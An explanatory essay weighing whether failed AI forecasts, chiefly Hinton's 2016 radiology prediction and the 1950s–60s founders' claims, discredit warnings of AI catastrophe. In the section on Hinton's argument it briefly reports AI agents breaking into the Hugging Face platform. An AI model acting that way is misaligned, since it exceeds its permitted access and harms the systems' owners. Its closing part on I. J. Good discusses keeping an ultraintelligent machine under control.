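# Failed AI predictions and the credibility of scientists' warnings about AI risk

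## What the argument says and whom it is aimed at

Several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that it could cause a catastrophe, and some say it could cause human extinction. One common reply is about the scientists more than the technology. AI researchers have made confident predictions since the 1950s, many of which failed, and critics conclude that the public should discount what the same people, or the same profession, predict now. Their favourite example is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans.

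In September 2026, the conservative American site Townhall ran an article based on that example. A clip was circulating of an interview in which Hinton explained why he had been wrong. He had expected computers to surpass people at reading scans within five years, and radiology to disappear as a result. Ten years later, the profession still exists and is projected to grow. The Townhall writer concludes that AI will above all raise productivity, without necessarily eliminating jobs, and that everyone is making predictions about industries they know little about. The writer then asks how much confidence politicians and activists deserve when they call for bans and heavy rules based on even weaker assumptions, if the "godfather of AI" can be this wrong about a field next to his own. The article ends by urging readers to trust the market.

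The writer never mentions extinction or anything Hinton has said about losing control of AI. Congress was arguing over those warnings that month, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes. The writer goes from a mistake about hospital staffing to a view about legislation without addressing them. The first lesson is also a prediction about AI, and in the next sentence the writer complains that everybody's predictions rest on ignorance.

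### The scientists who warn

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simulated neurons. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, and he worked at Google from 2013 to 2023, according to WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). In May 2023 he and Bengio headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement declares that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton spoke more urgently on 16 September 2026, when he briefed members of Congress behind closed doors and told reporters afterwards that AI "is going to get out of control unless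 we do something". He said lawmakers had "maybe a year" to act, in remarks that NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) relays from NBC News.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the 2023 statement when it came out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement makes a claim about priorities and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about.

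Many experts disagree with them. Meta's leaders did not sign, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. The three winners of the 2018 award are therefore split two to one. Field also surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some respondents must hold both opinions. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the survey is better evidence that experts are divided than of the exact proportions.

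The signatories' standing matters because of deference, which means moving your beliefs towards someone else's because of who they are, rather than because you have checked their argument. Fisher and Severini (2025) give an example from 2023 in *Making AI Inevitable*. Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI because, he said, the alarm was loudest among the developers who had designed the technology. Fisher and Severini add that political leaders have often deferred to AI experts in this way, and that members of the public, most of whom understand little about how AI works, rely on cues from elites. The argument from failed predictions is aimed at people who defer like this. Anyone who believes in the danger because Hinton says so has good reason to ask how reliable he is, though the answer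 matters much less to someone who has worked through the case for the danger independently.

### The argument in premises

Few critics write the argument out in full. Its steps are these:

1. A scientist made a prediction about AI.
2. The prediction failed.
3. The failure shows that the scientist has poor judgement about AI's future.
4. The scientist's warning of catastrophe rests on the same judgement.
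5. So the warning deserves less belief.

Anyone can check premises 1 and 2 against the record, and in the radiology case Hinton concedes them. The disputed premises are 3 and 4.

Premise 3 is the step from a failed prediction to poor judgement. Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake, both of which Townhall quotes. The first is that demand for scans turned out to be elastic, so when AI made reading them cheaper, hospitals performed more of them. The second is that he misunderstood the job, because he based his picture of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Both reasons concern medicine rather than AI, so a defender can say that Hinton misjudged hospitals while his judgement of AI was sound. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, in The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), uses the same facts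 to criticise Hinton, arguing that he went wrong because he made claims far outside his own field without asking what radiologists do.

Cantrill can also use that diagnosis to support premise 4, which links the old error to the present warning. He writes that a catastrophe involves a long chain of causes across many fields, and that understanding one link does not amount to understanding the chain. On this account, an AI scientist who predicts engineered pathogens or nuclear disaster repeats the radiology mistake on a larger scale. One objection to premise 4 is that a warning may rest on arguments that anyone can inspect, or on evidence that did not exist in 2016. At the September briefing, Hinton cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source software platform, and called the incident a "little Chernobyl". The comparison may be disputed,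 but it does not depend on what he once believed about radiologists.

Hinton's own remarks give the critics some support. As Fisher and Severini report, he has said that optimists and pessimists about AI are ultimately divided by disposition, not technical disagreement, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed". People have less reason to defer to a warning that comes from temperament than to one that comes from technical knowledge. But Premise 4 requires the forecast and the warning to share a fault, and the same temperament doesn't seem to explain the radiology forecast, which was, if anything, too hopeful about how soon the technology would transform medicine.

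The argument has a further gap when critics turn from Hinton to the other signatories. Bengio, Russell and Norvig did not make the radiology forecast. To apply the argument to them, a critic has to treat AI scientists as a reference class, a group of past cases used to judge the odds of a new one. The past cases are the predictions of the field's founders, who expected human-level machines decades too early. Premises 3 and 4 are then about the judgement of a profession, and the critic has to show that today's members share the founders' weakness.

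### Three kinds of statement

The word "prediction" in premise 1 covers three very different kinds of statement. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do by some date. Hinton made one when he said that computers would read scans better than any human within five years. A deployment forecast predicts how far people will use AI, or how it will affect jobs and institutions, by some date. Hinton made one of these too when he said that radiology would be finished as a profession in the same five years. A risk warning claims that AI has some chance of causing very large harm, and it often has no date attached. Hinton's remark that AI will get out of control "unless we do something" is a conditional risk warning, so it would not be false if people acted and the harm did not happen.

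The three often appear together. In 2016 Hinton predicted the effect on jobs because he expected the capability, though a machine can master a task without displacing the people who used to do it. At the 2026 briefing he gave his warning along with a capability forecast that he attributed to other researchers, who once estimated that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, was 30 or 50 years away and now estimate that it is only a few years away. That forecast can be checked much sooner than the warning.

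The strength of the radiology example depends on what kind of statement a critic uses it against. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used it in the spring of 2026 against technology executives who expect AI to destroy jobs on a huge scale, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. He pointed out that AI is now used throughout radiology and there are still too few radiologists. This compares one deployment forecast with another. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) does the same, setting the old forecast beside a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, although technicians run the scanners and radiologists interpret the results. A critic who uses the failure against a warning of extinction is comparing two different kinds of statement, and premise 4 alone has to justify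 that step.

Track record and calibration both describe how good a forecaster someone is. A track record is all of a person's past predictions, right and wrong, compared with what happened. One famous miss is a single entry, and Hinton's record would also have to include his early commitment to neural networks, at a time when, as he told WBUR, most people in AI thought the approach was nonsense. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. If she is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance will happen. She will still be wrong on about three such predictions in ten, so one failure is weak evidence of bad calibration unless she had claimed to be nearly certain.

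### Three conclusions

The phrase "less belief" in the argument's last line does not specify what anyone should do. Critics draw three different conclusions from it, each needing more support than the one before: that one should not defer to the scientist giving the warning, that the risk is small, and that governments should not regulate.

Refusing to defer to Hinton on AI risk requires the weakest premise, which is that his word is a poor guide on the subject. It leaves open whether the risk is real. The title of Dans (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, separates the same two questions.

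A reader needs evidence about the risk to conclude that it is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent on her own, but has raised it to 10 percent out of respect for Hinton. If she loses that respect, she goes back to 2 percent, but she has learned nothing that would lower her estimate to zero. In a September 2026 interview, Huang objected that the 10 percent chance of doom often quoted in this debate has no scientific basis, according to a Chinese account, *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026). If he is right, nobody should rely on the 10 percent, but his objection does not provide a lower figure to replace it.

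Cantrill also offers separate evidence in The Observation Deck. He holds that the physical risks look "much more diffuse and attenuated" once one follows the proposed routes to disaster step by step, and he relies on a report from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's researchers consulted 11 colleagues with expertise in fields such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. They deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop, and asked instead what capabilities an AI would need to do each kind of harm. The report is evidence about how hard the routes are, but it cannot settle how likely AI is to acquire those capabilities. It would be equally strong evidence if Hinton had been right about radiologists.

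The case against regulation needs still more support, because it also depends on the drawbacks of the rules and what else they might achieve. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican at Hinton's briefing, said there that even a 1 percent chance of AI endangering humanity would be reason to take the matter seriously, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean report. He had already tried to speed through a bill meant to keep AI agents under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders, who hosted the briefing, has other reasons for wanting limits, including lost jobs and harm to children, which would still apply if extinction were proved impossible. Opponents of regulation also have reasons that don't depend on Hinton's record. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued that emergency rules would make the United States lose the race with China.

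Huang does not draw the third conclusion. In the September interview, he said that he loves Hinton but hates his predictions about radiologists and doom, and that he does not oppose regulation as such (董, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, in Chinese). *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and backed auditors for AI companies in the same conversation. The Townhall writer starts from the same failed forecast but opposes new rules altogether.

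People disagree about how much the record of failed predictions should count. Some say it discredits the warnings. Others say it has no bearing on them, because the warnings should be judged by the evidence and arguments for them. A third group says that how much the record counts is a matter of degree and that it applies to all sides, so the predictions of people who dismissed AI's progress or its dangers should be judged too.

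## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Hinton made the forecast in Toronto on 27 October 2016, at a one-day conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school, organised the event. He appeared on a panel with three other machine-learning researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. About 600 executives, investors, researchers and officials attended, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016).

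Hinton said in October 2016 that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, would do better than radiologists. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we got plenty of radiologists already" (Quartz, 2023). He also compared working radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. The five-year period ended in October 2021, and the ten-year period ends in late October 2026.

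The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the talk, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that no one else on stage objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Sutton nods in agreement in the video of the talk. Bengio, who later signed the statement on extinction alongside Hinton, was among those who did not object, but silence on a panel is weak evidence of agreement.

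Hinton forecast that AI would read scans better than radiologists (a capability forecast) and that hospitals would not need radiologists (a deployment forecast). He also advised people to stop training radiologists immediately. On stage, he gave dates only for the capability forecast. He implied the deployment forecast through the image of the coyote and through his advice, which makes sense only if the work is about to disappear. Hinton now dates the deployment forecast too, and says he predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years.

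Gans separates the forecast from the advice for a different reason. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could do with images, but whether to train more doctors depends on many things outside his field.

### Whether AI reads scans better

The strongest evidence for AI comes from breast screening. *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from physician Robert Wachter's 2026 book on AI in medicine, describes a 2023 Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system read each scan first. One radiologist signed off on the scans it classified as benign, and two radiologists read any it flagged as suspicious. Screening detected 20 percent more cancers in the AI-assisted group, and false positives were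 rare in both groups. Radiologists also did 44 percent less reading in the AI-assisted group, which saved nearly 37,000 readings and implies that they still did about 47,000.

Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* mentions a 2026 Swedish result that points to the same conclusion. Women who had AI-assisted screening had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some cancers found between screenings are ones that readers missed earlier, so the lower number suggests that AI-assisted reading catches tumours that matter.

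Both results concern radiologists working with AI, whereas Hinton's forecast was about AI doing better than radiologists. A radiologist using AI can outperform two doctors even if the AI alone would not, because people and machines miss different things. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives a hypothetical example in Knowable Magazine, in which an AI tool finds 95 percent of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists find 90 percent. The tool is better on average, but a radiologist will still find some of the nodules it misses.

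Direct comparisons also favour AI on particular tasks. Quartz reported in 2023 that AI predictions were more accurate than those of almost two-thirds of radiologists. In the same year, University of Warwick researchers found an AI system at least as accurate as doctors on 35 of 37 conditions in X-rays, according to a French report, *Le PDG du plus grand réseau hospitalier public des USA*. How far such results vindicate Hinton depends on what he meant by "better than radiologists". If he meant better than the typical radiologist, AI had arguably reached that standard on some tasks by 2023, two years after his first date and well within his fallback. But it had not surpassed all radiologists, since more than a third were still at least as accurate as the AI. Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* raised this ambiguity in 2017, asking whether the machines would beat all radiologists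 at all hospitals.

The evidence that AI can read a whole scan is weaker. Most of the tools on the market look for a single condition, while a radiologist has to look for any abnormality. Wachter describes a demonstration in which an AI system for arm fractures found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone it had not been trained on. A patient with unexplained weight loss may have any of hundreds of conditions, and the radiologist reading the abdominal scan has to consider all of them. She may also have to compare the scan with an ultrasound from four months earlier and an MRI from two years earlier, allowing for the differences between the methods. The patient's history can also change what an image means. Wachter recalls that in the early 1980s a colleague would call a faintly smudged chest X-ray normal in a straight man of 50 but a sign of AIDS-related pneumonia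 in a gay man of 26.

General-purpose AI models might overcome the limit of one condition per tool, since people can ask them about anything in an image. But Stanford researchers found that such models can do very well on chest X-ray tests without receiving any X-rays, and can describe in detail how they reached findings from images they never had. If a model can pass a test without the images, its score is poor evidence that it can read them. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes the work, which had not yet been peer-reviewed.

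Results can also get worse outside the laboratory. In the 1990s, American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer aids for mammography, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The aids' accuracy fell sharply in ordinary practice. Wachter attributes this to doctors' fear of missing a cancer, which tends to make them order a biopsy when the computer flags something, even if they would have judged it harmless on their own.

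The capability forecast therefore missed its five-year date. Ten years later, it looks right or nearly right for some narrow tasks, especially screening for a single disease, but unproven for the full reading that radiologists do.

### Whether hospitals need fewer radiologists

The deployment forecast did much worse. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Gans quotes a lower 2025 average of $520,000 from the writer Deena Mousa, which is still more than 48 percent above the 2015 average.

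Critics often add that the profession will grow by 26 percent. Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* traces this figure to a 30-year projection that the American College of Radiology published in 2025. That is less than 1 percent a year. The figure is also a projection of the supply of radiologists, and is weak evidence of how many of them hospitals will need once AI improves.

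The best-known numbers come from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. It had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and just over 400 by 2025, a rise of 55 percent, more than five times the national rate. Over the same period it adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology and cardiology. One measures kidney volume, which staff used to measure by hand. After hearing Hinton's prediction, Matthew Callstrom, who chairs the radiology department, and his colleagues set up a team to assess such tools. Mayo's experience shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI while hiring many radiologists, but not that AI caused the hiring, since a famous hospital may be growing for other reasons.

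The advice to stop training radiologists is harder to justify than either forecast, because training takes so long. In the United States, a radiologist spends four years in medical school, a preliminary year in general medicine, four years in a radiology residency and usually one or two more in a subspecialty, as a trainee explains in The New Republic. A student who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016 would have finished in 2026 or 2027, around Hinton's fallback date. Turning that student away would have been justified only if Hinton was right about hospitals' need for radiologists in the late 2020s and the decades after.

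Some students did turn away from radiology. The trainee knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, which were common in the press in the late 2010s. Wachter reports that graduates of American medical schools took only 41 percent of radiology residency places in 2020, because students had decided that the field was too risky. Others could take the remaining places, so the figure measures American students' interest better than the number of radiologists in training. By 2024, however, nearly twice as many American medical students were choosing diagnostic radiology as in 2020, and in 2025 residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places. The present shortage would be worse if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice.

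### Why the jobs survived

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Diagnosis takes up about a third of radiologists' working time, according to Mousa, whom Gans quotes. They also oversee examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide how technicians should carry out scans. Interventional radiologists perform procedures on patients. The radiologist John Mongan told Wachter that the people who predicted replacement "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Anyone who asked could have learned about these other duties. Data Skeptic listed many of them in 2017, and Gans and his co-authors, who examined the forecast for their book *Prediction Machines*, identified five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term.

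Hinton himself stresses that hospitals do more scans as AI makes reading them cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's hospitals take 100,000 scans a year and a radiologist needs 12 minutes to read each one. That makes 20,000 hours of reading, enough work for 20 radiologists who each read for 1,000 hours a year. If AI cuts the reading time to 6 minutes, and doctors order twice as many scans because they are cheaper and quicker to get, the reading still takes 20,000 hours and the city still needs 20 radiologists.

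The city in this example needs as many radiologists as before only because the number of scans doubles. If scans had risen by 25 percent, the work would have shrunk to 12,500 hours and the city would have needed 12 or 13 radiologists. American radiology caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal article that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. With that growth, cutting the average reading time by more than a fifth would have reduced the need for radiologists. But hospitals are short of them, which suggests that AI has not yet saved close to that much time.

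Wachter reports that most radiologists don't find that today's AI tools make them more efficient, except for tools that screen for a single disease. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, compares the tools to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards. In an experiment that Quartz describes, radiologists with AI assistance did no better on average than those without it, and they took significantly longer. They gave the AI's information too little weight and didn't account for its overlap with what they had already seen. Quiroz-Gutierrez also points out that demand for health care has grown as Americans have aged and more of them have gotten insurance. Hinton's point about demand is sound economics, but it probably explains less of the past decade than he suggests.

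Growth in demand also protects radiologists' scan-reading jobs only while each scan still takes some of a radiologist's time. If AI reads scans entirely on its own, no increase in the number of scans will restore those jobs.

For now, payment rules and legal risk keep a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI system missed a diagnosis. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one software fault could harm far more patients than one careless doctor could. FDA rules slow the technology down further. A company usually has to get separate approval for each condition its software detects, which takes many months and can cost more than $1 million, and it must apply again if it retrains the model.

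### The dispute in New York

Mitchell Katz, who runs the public hospital system NYC Health + Hospitals, challenged those rules on 25 March 2026 at a panel held by Crain's New York Business. His system has 11 hospitals and treats more than a million New Yorkers a year. He said that his hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulations. He wanted AI to read mammograms and other scans first, with radiologists checking only the results it flagged as abnormal, and he spoke of major savings. He asked the other hospital heads on the panel whether there was any reason not to press New York State to change its rules.

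They were sympathetic. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital group with little money to spare, said the change would be a game changer. David Lubarsky of Westchester Medical Center said that the AI his network uses on mammograms is better than human readers. When it clears a woman who is not at high risk, he said, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the boast about beating humans to Katz, but the French account gives it to Lubarsky.)

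The error rate is impressive, but it is low partly because cancer is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 50 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. A reader who cleared everyone without looking would make only 50 errors, and one who caught 47 of the cancers would make about 3. To show that the AI beats people, Lubarsky would need the error rate for radiologists reading the same mammograms.

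Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that the idea was naive and dangerous, according to Infobae's *Cáncer de mama* (2026). Futurism reports him saying that using AI alone to read scans "would immediately result in patient harm and death", and that hospitals are happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it is legal. Katz and Suhail both have money at stake, because Katz wants to spend less on radiologists and Suhail works as one.

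Katz and Suhail disagree about why AI does not already read scans alone. Katz thinks the technology is ready and the law is holding it back. On his view, Hinton's capability forecast came true for mammograms within the ten years, and regulation is the main reason for the delayed effect on jobs. Suhail thinks the law is protecting patients from technology that is "nowhere near" good enough. The Swedish trial does not settle this disagreement, because one radiologist still read every scan that the AI classified as benign, and Katz wants to remove that reader. A trial of his plan would have to measure how many cancers the AI misses when no radiologist checks those scans. Even Katz would keep radiologists for the abnormal results, so he is proposing much less than the end of the profession.

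### Hinton's corrections

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years (between 2033 and 2038). The trainee who reports this complains that such predictions "can always be updated" however often they fail. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another talk, in which Hinton said he had been out by a factor of about three, which would turn his original five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031.

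In May 2025, when Steve Lohr of The New York Times asked Hinton about the forecast, he changed its content as well as its date. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI systems to interpret most scans together, which would make radiologists more accurate and "a whole lot more efficient".

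Hinton gave his fullest explanation in June 2026, in an interview with the technology outlet Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He gave the two reasons that Townhall quotes, the elastic demand for scans and his misunderstanding of the job. When the interviewer suggested that he had merely been early, he agreed that he had been "way early". He expects AI to end up reading nearly all scans, with hospitals perhaps consulting radiologists on a few very tricky ones, while radiologists continue other work such as discussing treatment with patients. This prediction goes further than the partnership he had described a year earlier, and he put no date on it. He also played down the original remark, saying that he had not thought of it as a public statement and that "It was just a lecture at a hospital". He may have said something similar at a hospital, but he made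 the famous remark at a conference.

"Wrong on timing" is a fair description of Hinton's capability forecast. AI has improved at reading scans and already matches or surpasses radiologists on some tasks, so a reader can reasonably see the forecast as coming true later than he predicted. But Hinton had called the five-year date completely obvious, so missing it still counts against his confidence.

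The phrase does not fit the deployment forecast. Both reasons Hinton gave in 2026 cast doubt on whether better AI leads to fewer radiologists at all. If cheaper reading leads to more scans, and if radiologists have other work to do, then he was wrong about how the technology would affect jobs as well as about the date. Hinton seems to accept this. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists in future than today, he said that he didn't know for sure. Wachter is more willing to defend the original direction. He suspects that hospitals will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans, but that this will take several decades.

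Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is also hard to reconcile with his defence that he meant only image analysis. If he expected AI to take over only that task, he had no good reason to tell people to stop training for the whole job. Being wrong only about timing would not excuse the advice either, because he said to stop "now". Even if Wachter is right about the next several decades, hospitals needed the radiologists who began training in 2016.

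In the same interview, Hinton argued that demand for help from call centres is not so elastic and that the staff often don't know the right answer, so AI "will replace all of them". The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple requests have found that their human agents now spend longer on each call and do more for the customer. Hinton took demand into account this time, but he again made a sweeping forecast about the deployment of AI in a job outside his field.

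## What the first AI researchers predicted

Critics who want to discount the other signatories along with Hinton cite forecasts that the field's founders made in the 1950s and 1960s. For Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating the risks of advanced AI, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts. He found that some of the founders were far too optimistic, but that people commonly exaggerate the claims in the famous quotations.

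### The famous quotations

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the oldest and most modest of these texts, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of the following summer finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems", but they did not predict a machine with human intelligence by any date. Even so, Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy explaining, fifty years later, that the meeting had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

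McCarthy and his three co-authors also wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the capacity of computers. If that was right, a few clever people might overcome it quickly. In 1961 Marvin Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.

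Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, committed themselves to dates. Herbert Simon had presented the paper on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
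3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

The deadline was November 1967. The chess prediction came true about 30 years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The win also required vastly more powerful computers, according to Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a post on an economics blog. The other three predictions are harder to assess, because people disagree about which theorems are important and which music is good. Simon told his audience that a competent judge already found music by the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, "aesthetically interesting", so on a generous reading the third prediction had nearly come true when he made it.

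Simon never gave up the predictions. In an email exchange from the year after Kasparov's defeat, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not explain how he had judged their success. The chess prediction came true only if one ignores the words "within ten years", and without that deadline it was a much safer prediction.

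Simon had little evidence to draw on in 1957, and he admitted that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One told the letter O from the letter A, another proved theorems, and another played a fair game of checkers. From these he concluded that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". The founders' view of chess helps explain the prediction. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue, however, could only play chess. Hinton made a similar mistake when he treated reading scans as the whole of radiology, which gives critics a real reason to put him in the same reference class as the founders.

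Simon's most quoted line is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online catalogue of failed AI predictions, takes it from a 1965 book and gives 1985 as the deadline. Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. Both dates passed more than 40 years ago, and machines still cannot do all the work that people do.

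Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because in the rest of the passage Simon expects people to keep working. Simon was applying comparative advantage, under which machines take over the tasks where their lead over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. He expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unstructured problems and providing services face to face. This context softens his forecast about deployment more than his forecast about capability, because under comparative advantage people could still have work even if machines were able to do every job. Simon wrote that machines would be "technologically" capable of any work before he turned to what would happen "economically". Critics therefore represent his capability forecast accurately, and it failed. Unlike Hinton in 2016, though, Simon did not infer that a profession would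 lose its workers because a machine could do their work.

In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would lie beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers were becoming unbeatable at chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation. People can disagree about whether today's AI fits his description, but if it does, he was about 30 years late, much as Simon was on chess, and if it doesn't, his prediction has yet to come true.

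The most extravagant quotation may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published journalist Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". No such machine had appeared by 1978. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months. A later historian found that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

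Minsky's denial is also weakly supported. He remembered sharing McCarthy's view at the time that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Critics don't much need the *Life* quotation, because what Minsky wrote in 1967 is confident enough to support their point.

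### I. J. Good's wrong dates

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good got his dates wrong too, but he also gave a warning. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the date and estimated the cost at roughly $500 million, within a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. In 1970 he moved his estimate to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2004, the end of his last range.

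Good warned in the 1959 report that machines able to design better machines would lead either to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. He set out his reasoning more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities can design better machines than people can. Those machines can design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

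Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* observes that people who quote this passage almost always leave out the condition about control. They also leave out the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good therefore hoped the machine would be built early, even as he worried about controlling it.

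I. J. Good's wrong dates do not discredit his warning about ultraintelligent machines. He based his estimate of 1978 on an analogy with evolution. Animals took billions of years to evolve, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he supposed that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only slightly more than that. His argument about control does not rely on this analogy or on any date. If the first ultraintelligent machine comes in 2078 rather than 1978, people will still have to keep it under control.

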